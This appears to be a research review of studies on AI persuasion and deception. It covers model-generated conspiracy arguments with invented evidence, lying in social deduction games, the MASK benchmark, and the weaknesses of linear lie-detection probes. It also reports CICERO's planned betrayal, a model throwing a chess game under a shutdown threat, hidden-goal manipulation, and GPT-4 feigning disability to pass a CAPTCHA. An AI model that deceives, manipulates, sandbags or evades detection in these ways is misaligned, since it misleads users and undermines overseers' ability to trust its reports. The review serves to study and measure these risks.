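Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, suggest that truth may help a model persuade people when they are confident in their own answers, but not when they are unsure. Psychology students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. Students had been about 90% confident, on average, in their answers to the first four. When the model contradicted a student on the first question, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was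 right and 57% if it was wrong. On the last question, where students had been only about 20% confident, this advantage disappeared. In the first experiment, the model persuaded students on that question 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

A listener who knows something about the subject can therefore resist a false claim somewhat better than one who is guessing. This also fits the quiz, in which people knew most of the answers.

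A third experiment, with 420 students, tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. For the last question, the researchers picked one that the student had got right with great confidence, and the model argued against the correct answer. Among students who saw the correct answer after every question, the model changed the minds of 67% if it had been right four times before, and 21% if it had been wrong four times. Among students who never saw the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance.

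### Talking people into conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested false claims that matter more to people than quiz answers do. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which meant rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false.

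The prompt allowed the models to invent evidence, except in one experiment, where it told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The last column gives the share of a model's supporting claims that the fact-checker rated below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
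| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it raised belief in one group about as much as it lowered belief in the other. The study compared ratings before and after the conversation, without a control group, because earlier studies had found almost no drift. If ratings would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the true effects in the top row would be 15.6 points up and 10.1 down. Drift would therefore change how close the two effects are, but not the gap of almost 26 points between the groups.

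The averages also don't show that large shifts in belief were more common when the model argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more in that case, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Arguments for a theory mostly left people thinking that there might be some truth to it.

Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, so its persuasiveness did not depend entirely on false claims. It could deceive without lying by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Telling it to be accurate cut its overall effect by more than half. Costello and colleagues attribute this drop largely to the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. By their figures, though, the effect was also about a third smaller when the model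 argued for the theory, and that accounts for slightly more than half of the drop.

GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was instructed to promote it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points. These results are evidence about the model's propensity to deceive, but only weak evidence about its skill.

Every participant who had heard arguments for a theory then read that the AI had probably misled them, and GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after this correction, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the damage. But a rebuttal is also an argument against the theory, and people who heard only arguments against it ended 12.1 points below where they started, so some of the false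 persuasion may have survived. The last rating also came straight after the correction, so it can't show whether the belief returned later.

Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. In the experiment with the newest models, each person wrote one mock social media post before the conversation and another after it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Claude and Grok each raised that share by about 9 points when they argued for the theory, but these increases could be due to chance.

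### Invented statistics

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested fabricated numbers more directly, but with only 33 participants. Each person read two written arguments and had four debates with GPT-4o mini. In one type of debate, the model could invent statistics and sources if it had no real ones. In another, it also had the participant's personal details, and three copies of the model worked together on each reply. This second type had a 51% chance of moving people towards the model's side, compared with 32% for an argument written by a person.

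With 33 people per condition, the margin of error on that difference is about 23 points. The model also had three chances to answer the participant in the debate but none in the written argument. No condition required real statistics, so the experiment can't show whether the invented ones were more persuasive than true ones would have been.

The larger studies suggest that false claims don't make a model more persuasive. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to use made-up information didn't add to its effect, although Anthropic's most persuasive prompt in 2024 did allow invented facts. In the conspiracy experiments, Gemini's claims were false twice as often as Claude's, but Gemini raised belief less. Including something that looks like evidence does seem to matter. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations meant to reduce conspiracy beliefs, found that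 forbidding the model to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments cut its effect by about 7 points. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

### Debaters and canvassers

The human persuaders in the quiz wanted to win, but they were not chosen for their skill. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited skilled persuaders. The paper covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with a person or a model, without being told which.

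| Persuaders | Number | Effect in points | Models' lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top online workers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions themselves, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 4.6-point lead comes from comparing them with the models' average over three experiments. They were 6.0 points behind the models in their own experiment.

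For the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their 1.0-point gain in persuasiveness could be due to chance. Across 275 people, no individual's estimated persuasiveness reached the models' average.

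The models lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited them to human length and speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models normally wrote over five times as much in under a second. With replies of about 55 words and a 92-second delay, the models were exactly level with the debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The models still wrote slightly more per conversation, roughly 350 words against 280, because their conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the debaters' averaged 4.7. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which matters more.

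### Counting claims, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues think the models are more persuasive because they supply more information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The lower figure for accurate claims is only weak evidence that accuracy doesn't help, because the two counts rise and fall together and there are only 13 averages to compare.

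One comparison fits the explanation badly. The coached debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation, judging by the published increase, and the slowed-down models made about 12, yet both had the same effect. Either the debaters chose better claims or they had some other advantage that the number of claims doesn't measure.

Participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", but these ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Participants could not look anything up without leaving the conversation, so their impressions probably depended on how plausible the claims sounded.

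Liu and colleagues instead attributed Claude's lead in the quiz to how certain it sounded. Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used them more were more successful. In the later experiments, the models used fewer such words than people and still won, so confident wording can't explain their advantage in general.

### Money for a charity

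The fourth experiment measured how much of their own money people gave to charity. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people gave about 21p more after talking to Claude and 7p more after talking to a canvasser.

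The difference of 14.7p has a margin of error of about 3.4p, so Claude was clearly better in this setting. The paper's claim that it was over three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could be from 1.5p to 11.6p, and at the top of that range Claude would have been less than three times as effective.

### What was left after five to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone to answer again, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments did.

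| Persuaders | Straight after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| People | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of the models' effect remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The models' lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

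In *Levers*, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If an effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. The two studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest that most of the change fades within weeks and a small part lasts.

### Conditions that favoured the models

The lead of 5.9 points applies only to text, because nobody has run the same contest in speech. Typing suits a language model better than it suits debaters and canvassers, whose experience is mostly in speaking. In person, a canvasser can also use tone of voice and watch the other person's face. The chat program made typing harder for the human persuaders by disabling pasting and not letting them write while they waited for a reply, so they couldn't prepare answers in advance.

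The listeners were paid volunteers, and the persuaders were strangers to them. Paid volunteers stay for a 14-minute conversation that many people would leave after the first long message, which probably inflates the effects of both models and people. The inflation may be larger for models, since their advantage depends on listeners reading long messages. A friend or a doctor can also rely on trust that a stranger lacks. The models' lead held in participants' first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups, so it doesn't depend on one kind of volunteer.

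### Are newer models more persuasive?

The evidence on whether newer models are more persuasive is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models they tested, the most consistently persuasive. However, the models' effect averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments and about 12.9 over all three, so the models in the third experiment probably did slightly worse. That experiment took place about five months after the others and probably used the newest models.

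The difference is larger in the conspiracy experiments, where Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by almost twice as much as GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues still describe the newer models' effects as broadly similar to GPT-4o's. The newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation, and their participants were about a decade younger on average, so the gain may not come from greater skill.

### Inaccurate claims and lies

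In a deception game, the prompt lets readers tell whether a false claim is a lie or a mistake. In the policy conversations, a model would have to rely on what it learned in training to recognize a claim as false, and no game log records that. The fact-checker in those experiments counted errors regardless of their cause, so a model that misremembered an unemployment figure would get the same score as one that made it up.

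Some of the other experiments come closer to measuring lies. In the quiz, Claude's instructions identified the wrong answers, so it had reason to think they were false when it recommended them. The conspiracy experiments provide indirect evidence of lying. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its share of false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%, while the number of claims per conversation hardly changed (12.6 and 12.0). It replaced most of the false claims with true ones, so it must have been able to tell them apart to some extent. The remaining 5.9% are more likely to be honest errors, since the rate was nearly as high (4.0%) when the model argued against the theories.

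Listeners can't be relied on to tell honest error from deliberate deception. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students noticed that GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to mislead, was repeatedly wrong. When they rated possible reasons on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave honest error 5.7 and instructions to mislead 5.9.

A better test would be to ask the same model whether each false claim is true, in a new conversation with no instruction to persuade anyone. If the model rejects a claim that it used on a participant, that is good evidence that it lied. Costello and colleagues have put all their conversations online, so outsiders could run this test now. Only the researchers could run it for the policy experiments, because they have released just 24 of the transcripts.

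## What lying in a game shows about intent

Even good evidence that a model lied doesn't show that the lie was intentional in the sense that worries people. That would mean that the model lied to create a false belief, and that it would do so without anyone giving it the part of a liar. Getting there from a lie in a game takes four premises:

1. The model said something false.
2. It represented the statement as false.
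3. It said it in order to create a false belief.
4. It would do so without being assigned the role.

The table applies them to Lena, the killer in *Hoodwinked* who said she had been in the bathroom the whole time.

| Premise | What the game shows | What else a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| The statement was false | The log puts Lena in the hallway | Nothing |
| The model represented it as false | Lena's prompt records the killing | Neutral questions to a copy of the model, or a reading of its internal activity |
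| The aim was a false belief | The denial could help Lena survive the vote | The same meeting, changed so that the lie can't help |
| The model would lie without the role | Nothing, because the prompt made Lena the killer | A game where players choose their role, or a task outside games |

### Did the model represent the statement as false?

Lena's prompt gives the model grounds to treat the alibi as false, but that doesn't show the model used them. Accused people in detective stories usually deny everything, and a model could write a denial just by imitating those stories.

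Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *The MASK Benchmark* by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers when nothing is at stake. Most of their 1,500 examples pair a prompt that gives the model a reason to make a false statement with neutral questions about the same fact. The researchers ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count a statement under pressure that contradicts them as a lie. If the answers disagree, they treat the model as having no belief to lie about. They skip the neutral questions in one of the six kinds of example because the prompt supplies the facts privately, as in a deception game.

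To check their labels, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers, using prompts meant to take it out of its persona. Excluding evasive answers, its replies agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time. But not every model's self-reports can be trusted. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) questioned the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B about hidden goals and training. It confessed falsely on four of the 22 questions, claiming, for example, to have a hidden objective. The Villagers in *WOLF*, who labelled most of their own statements deceptive, may have been making the same kind of mistake.

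It is also hard to tell whether a model is lying when it plays a persona. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MASK in which the model speaks for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination. The model's manager wants the focus on a packaging defect, and the model tells a customer that a packaging defect triggered the recall. Hopkins and colleagues point out that this may not be a lie, because the model may hold different beliefs while it plays the spokesperson. They also had GPT-5 review the labels in their own collection of lies with access to all the facts, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

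*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as lying when it contradicts what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if it is playing a flat-earther at the time. This definition can settle cases about the shape of the Earth, but not Lena's case, because an ordinary assistant has no opinion about who killed Bryce.

A model gives better evidence of a belief when it acts on that belief in other situations. Cooney and colleagues trained two models to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When one of them translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. On new tasks where gender mattered but wasn't the topic, models trained this way from one base model showed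 the intended assumption in 60% of cases, and those from the other did so in 78%. There is no such evidence for many other models that researchers have trained to deceive. A model that has learned to call the sky green may believe that it is green, or may just give that answer automatically.

In a game, a player's moves can provide similar evidence. Innocent players have a reason to avoid being alone with a suspect. If a killer accuses Tim at the meeting and then follows him into an empty kitchen, its move is consistent with the facts in its prompt but not with its accusation.

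### Reading lies from a model's activations

Researchers can also look inside the model. As it processes text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations at one layer of the model. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to statements labelled honest or deceptive, so that deceptive ones get higher scores. They usually measure success by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive statement scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

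Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on Microsoft's Phi-4 using material from outside the game *Among Us*, then tested them on what the model did as a player. The probe trained on the best-known contrast, between honest and dishonest instructions, had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. The deception label mostly matches the impostor role, so a probe that recognised only the role would do almost as well on deception. When the evaluation included the system prompt, which states the player's role, the AUROC reached 1.000.

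A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a probe catches many lies without raising false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of models that use software tools under pressure, a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. When its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. The researchers replayed Gemini's runs through GLM-4.7-Flash and read GLM's activations, so the result shows that those activations carry signs of falsification in a transcript, but not what Gemini represented as false when it wrote the text.

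Cooney and colleagues repeated one of the most successful probe experiments, in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. The released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the paper described a score averaged over each response. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in the role-playing test. If players made 1,000 statements and 50 were lies, the probe would catch about 37 lies at the corrected rate, miss 13 and wrongly flag about 10 honest statements, so roughly one accusation in five would be wrong.

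The same study tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models that had been told, in various ways, to lie about trivia. All four worked better on more capable models. The study then tested the detectors on models trained to hide something, such as the ones that denied knowing the user's gender. On these models, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the percentage of lies and the percentage of honest answers it classifies correctly) fell from 85% to 52%, where guessing would give 50%. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 81% to 65%. A model judge that read the private reasoning scored 82%, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected the lies by looking for the hidden belief in that reasoning.

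A killer in a game lies because of its prompt, so the relevant results are the better ones, for prompted lies. But a model telling a prompted lie is also following instructions, which can distort a probe's score. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which the false answer obeys a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine earlier probes in their results table scored below chance on this test. The ninth scored high, but it scored below chance on some other tests. The probes had apparently learned to associate dishonesty with disobedience, and a probe with that flaw could score Lena's alibi as honest because the prompt encourages her to deceive.

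Some of these failures come from narrow training data. In the same study, when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, one of the earlier probes had an AUROC of 0.328, while a new probe trained partly on cases where the model was told to answer incorrectly had an AUROC of 0.976. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean tests failed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the AUROC back to about 0.98, even on styles absent from that data.

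Hopkins and colleagues trained models to answer whether they had lied. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but on other kinds it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, and mixing in more datasets didn't help. A probe that works on alibis in *Among Us* therefore needs a separate test on other lies, such as false claims about a player's own role, before anyone relies on it in Werewolf.

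### Was the aim to deceive?

Even a perfect lie detector would not show why a model lied. Park and colleagues' definition of deception requires only that a system regularly cause false beliefs in pursuit of some end other than the truth. To judge risk, they ask whether the system's behaviour would count as deceptive in a human. The killers in *Hoodwinked* fit this account fairly well, because the rules reward escape rather than honesty, and bystanders were usually less likely to vote for killers played by more advanced models. The account applies even though the killers' goal came from the prompt. This makes it useful for judging harm but limits what it can show about intent.

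CICERO, which Park and colleagues discuss, is a stronger example than the *Hoodwinked* killers because its developers had tried to make it honest. Meta built CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that it was ready to attack. CICERO had agreed to the invasion before it made the promise, so this was not an honest promise that it later broke.

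Intent can also be defined by what the speaker would do if the lie didn't work. Someone who lies to escape blame has no reason to keep lying once everyone has watched a video of what happened. A researcher could test Lena in three versions of the same meeting: a normal one, one where the others will read the game log before they vote, and one where the program has already fixed the result. If she gives the alibi only in the normal version, she probably gives it for its effect. If she gives it in all three, she may just be saying what accused people say. O'Gara reports no such comparison.

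Hopkins and colleagues have two chess prompts that come close to this. In one, the model is told that it plays well, and it finds the move that leads to checkmate. In the other, it is told that the developers will shut it down for good if its rating goes above a limit. It then picks a worse move and defends it when asked whether it was the best available. The model makes the bad move only under the threat, at least in this example. But the prompt also presents the limit as a rule, so the model could be obeying the rule rather than trying to mislead anyone about its strength.

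A deeper objection comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, the source of the twenty-questions example, which treats playing characters as central to what language models do. As von Klinski and colleagues explain it, training on internet text lets a model write as a climate scientist or as someone who thinks climate change is a hoax. Post-training makes a helpful and honest assistant the default character, but doesn't remove the others. On this view, the aim of deceiving Sally and Tim belongs to Lena, a character the prompt created, and the model no more intends to deceive them than an actor playing her would.

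This also limits what the three meetings could prove. An actor can play a swindler who gives up when the police produce a video, and a model can play a killer who adapts in the same way. The test would show that the character lies for a purpose, but not that the model has that purpose when nobody has asked it to play the character. Von Klinski and colleagues still count falsehoods told in character as lies, because the user reads the same false sentence either way.

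Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against reading scheming into anecdotes. Ren and colleagues similarly say that single cases can be suggestive but can't measure how often models lie. For example, when a player asked CICERO where it had been during a ten-minute outage, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped CICERO's position by making it seem human. CICERO may also have been repeating the kind of excuse people give in chats, without a plan. Bob's successful alibi in *Hoodwinked* is also an anecdote, and a single transcript fits both readings equally well.

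### Letting the model choose the role

A game can provide some evidence about the last premise if it lets players choose whether to deceive. Olson and colleagues designed *LieCraft* to offer this choice. Five models play three missions. At the start of each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a Cooperator, who helps the mission, or a Defector, who sabotages it. The program tells the Defectors what everyone chose. Players pass around a hand of cards, play one each, talk, and vote on whether to continue. At the end, the Cooperators can accuse someone.

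Defectors score extra points if they sabotage the mission and escape accusation. Their sabotage can pass for bad luck with the cards, since five Cooperators who play perfectly still produce three sabotage cards in about 9% of missions. Olson and colleagues chose the rewards so that neither role would be the obvious choice. They estimate that Defectors earn more on average, which is meant to make up for the risk of getting caught.

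Olson and colleagues ran over 1,000 games with 12 models, using the same rules under ten themes that included hospitals, policing and a fantasy quest. Propensity, which is how often a model chooses Defector, is separate from skill at deception, which is how often it then outscores the Cooperators. The table gives the share of missions in which each model chose Defector, calculated from the published cooperation rates. The skill rating covers play in both roles and starts at 25.

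| Model | Chose Defector, average | Lowest and highest theme | Overall skill rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 0% to 26% | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 11% | 0% to 33% | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 1% to 43% | 29.4 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 0% to 61% | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 22% | 4% to 88% | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 24% | 3% to 71% | 23.2 |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 2% to 44% | 25.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | 27% | 8% to 69% | 25.1 |
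| DeepSeek-Qwen | 28% | 15% to 46% | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 31% | 11% to 52% | 25.7 |
| Gemma3-27B | 47% | 0% to 88% | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 71% to 87% | 21.8 |

A model's willingness to deceive differs from its skill at deceiving. Claude rarely chose to deceive but was the best at it when it did, while Gemini chose to deceive four times out of five and was rated near the bottom for skill. Claude defected in only perhaps 50 to 70 missions, though, so its success rate of nearly half has a margin of error of about 13 points. More than 90% of those defections came from two themes, fantasy and crime. The morality is reversed in the crime theme, where the alternative to finishing the job is giving in to undercover police, so a Defector there isn't necessarily the villain.

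A mission's theme often affected the defection rate more than the choice of model did. Qwen2.5 chose Defector in 88% of fantasy missions and at most 29% of missions in any other theme, which fits the suspicion that models play the villain when a scenario is obviously a game. Gemma3-12B did the opposite, defecting in 8% of fantasy missions and 69% of those set in a financial crisis. Only Gemini defected at a similar rate across all themes. For most of the others, an overall defection rate depends as much on the mix of themes as on the model.

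Olson and colleagues conclude that every model they tested is willing to act unethically and to lie outright. The models' choice of roles is only weak evidence that they are willing to act unethically, because the rules offer the Defector role as a legitimate way to score points, and a model may pick it only for the rewards. When the researchers multiplied every reward by ten, most of the open models they tested hardly changed their choices, but some reacted to a change in the reward for accusing a Defector. This suggests that the choices depend partly on the rewards, as they should if the models are playing to win.

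The evidence for outright lying is even weaker. GPT-4o sorted the successful deceptive remarks into falsehoods, omissions, blame-shifting and influence. The share of falsehoods was zero for ten of the 12 models and highest for DeepSeek-Qwen, at 9%. *LieCraft* therefore measures whether a model will take a deceptive role, but provides little evidence about whether it will choose to tell a lie.

An experiment shows that training can change a model's propensity to deceive without improving its skill. Olson and colleagues edited the parameters of the open models to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models chose Defector much more often, while the Qwen and Llama models changed less. The edits did not change the models' size, and the altered models became worse at achieving their goals.

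### Lying under pressure, and whether size matters

MASK is less like a game than *LieCraft*, since nobody has to win and Ren and colleagues left out examples with obviously fictional settings. The leading models they highlight lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. The decision to lie is the model's, but many of the prompts still assign it a job that gives it a reason to, such as speaking for a company with something to hide.

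The paper's result on model size depends on the measure of honesty. Across 27 models, those that took more computation to train had lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of −0.60 (−1 would mean that honesty always fell as computation rose). But the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so it counts evasive answers as honest, along with examples where the model has no belief to contradict, which are common for small models. When the researchers left out the examples where a model had no belief, the correlation weakened. When they used a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies at least once in ten attempts, the correlation disappeared.

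The Qwen2.5 models show the problem, and they differ in little besides size. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives lies as a share of the cases where the model either lied or was explicitly honest.

| Parameters | Lied | Explicitly honest | Lies among these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.4% | 15.9% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 26.9% | 25.7% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 33.8% | 30.7% | 52% |
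| 7 billion | 39.0% | 28.9% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 47.7% | 26.5% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 43.9% | 28.7% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 49.2% | 23.2% | 68% |

The smallest model has the best honesty score, 84.6%, but was explicitly honest in only 15.9% of cases. The largest model lied more than three times as often, mostly because it far more often had a clear belief and gave a clear answer. It also lied more often within those cases, 68% of the time compared with 49% for the smallest model. This gap may not show that the largest model is more willing to lie, because a small model that answered yes-or-no questions at random under pressure would contradict its own belief about half the time.

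Other model families don't show the same trend. The Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters lied in 23.5% of examples, the 70-billion model in 43.5% and the 405-billion model in 28.0%. Ren and colleagues say roughly in their abstract that larger models are not more honest. That is a fair summary, but the corrected figures don't support the stronger claim that larger models are more dishonest.

Hopkins and colleagues also found no steady trend with model size across 12 settings that include examples from MASK. The larger of two Qwen3 models lied slightly less than the smaller one (20.1% against 23.8%), while the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models lied much more (41.7% against 25.6%). The situation made a bigger difference than size. Every model lied in more than 76% of cases when the prompt gave it a reason to hide an ability, but in less than about 32% when lying meant agreeing with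 a mistaken user.

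## What the results show about danger

Language models could make deception more dangerous in two ways. People could use them to deceive others, for example in scams or election campaigns, and models could deceive the people who rely on them. Park and colleagues discuss both in their survey, the first as malicious use and the second as loss of control, and cite behaviour in games as part of the evidence. But skill at a game isn't enough to create either danger, and the table lists four other conditions.

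| Condition | A person uses a model to deceive others | A model deceives the person who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to targets | Someone has to bring the targets to the model and keep them reading | The user comes to the model |
| Repeated contact | Matters if the false belief has to last | Common, since users return and tasks can be long |
| Motive or instruction | The person supplies it, and the model has to comply | It has to come from the model's training or its task |
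| Weak checking | The targets can't check the claims, or don't | The user can't see what the model did, or doesn't look |

### When a person gives the orders

The instruction is the easiest condition to meet. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, the models agreed to argue for the assigned political position in every conversation. Those positions were ordinary, but models also comply on more extreme subjects. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives results from August 2025 for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models. All four tried to persuade on conspiratorial topics nearly every time. They tried less often on clearly harmful topics, but even the most cautious model didn't always refuse. GPT and Claude models have since improved on this test, while Gemini has got worse. Compliance depends on the developer,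 but a person can switch to another model after a refusal.

Access is harder, and the experiments on people don't test it, because researchers pay the participants to stay. The effect on a population depends on how many people would take part without payment:

change in the population = share of people who take part × effect on those people

Suppose a campaign approaches 10 million people, 1% of them finish a conversation, and support in that group rises by 10 percentage points. The campaign gains 10,000 supporters, or 0.1% of the people it approached. That could decide a very close vote, but not most votes. Chen and colleagues worry that persuaders could get around this low participation if people come to rely on AI systems for political information, because anyone who gains control of such a system also gains access to its users.

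A campaign might also have to return to the same people, since most of the models' effect on policy opinions was gone within five to ten months. None of the experiments described here tested whether several conversations about one issue change opinions more than a single conversation does. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude's advice less often after seeing through one of its false arguments, so repeated contact could make a deceiver less persuasive. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they saw the correct answers, which suggests that a scammer would do better with claims that the target can't soon check.

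### When nobody has told the model to deceive

A model that works as an assistant already has access to its user, often for a long time, so the second danger depends mostly on whether the model has a motive to deceive and whether anyone checks what it says. Social deduction games don't show whether a model has such a motive, and even *LieCraft* and MASK offer the model a deceptive role or a job with something to hide.

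Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested what happens when a model has a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Their nine studies at Google DeepMind involved Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In one condition, the prompt gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, the prompt gave it the goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A model judge then checked the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

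The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies in the first condition and 8.8% in the second, so a goal alone can produce some manipulation. But these tactics aren't always lies, since a warning meant to frighten someone can be accurate. And because the researchers chose the hidden goal, the 8.8% doesn't show how often the model would manipulate a user who had simply asked for help.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in simulated conversations where the prompt only asked the model to help someone decide. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", but the report gives no rate. The company's own experts accepted that this could affect users in rare cases. They thought severe harm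 very unlikely, because the model did poorly on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation.

The auditor in *LH-Deception* flagged more deception when it read the whole record. Most users don't read the whole record after a model finishes a long task.

### The step from games to the world

One reason to take the games seriously is that the killers in *Hoodwinked* were general-purpose models, and a short prompt was enough to make them lie. A scammer therefore doesn't have to train a special model. A sceptic can reply that writing a false sentence was never the hard part of fraud. A model helps a scammer by holding thousands of conversations at once, and no social deduction game measures that.

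Researchers now measure persuasion directly on people, so it no longer has to be inferred from games. Models have changed opinions more than expert debaters did and raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. But these studies measured opinions on a scale and donations to a real charity, not harmful acts. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to measuring a harmful decision by letting participants stake a bonus on an investment strategy they had just discussed with the model. People who had talked to the model were more likely to stake money than people who had read a set of one-sided cards. The stake was at most £1 in the UK and $1 in the US, though, and people may be more careful with their savings.

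The objection to the games themselves is that they reward lying, so they are poor evidence about settings that reward honesty. But ordinary tasks can also reward lying when the truth is an obstacle. In an example from Park and colleagues, GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep programs out, by pretending to be someone with a vision disability. This is one anecdote, and it doesn't show how often models would do the same.

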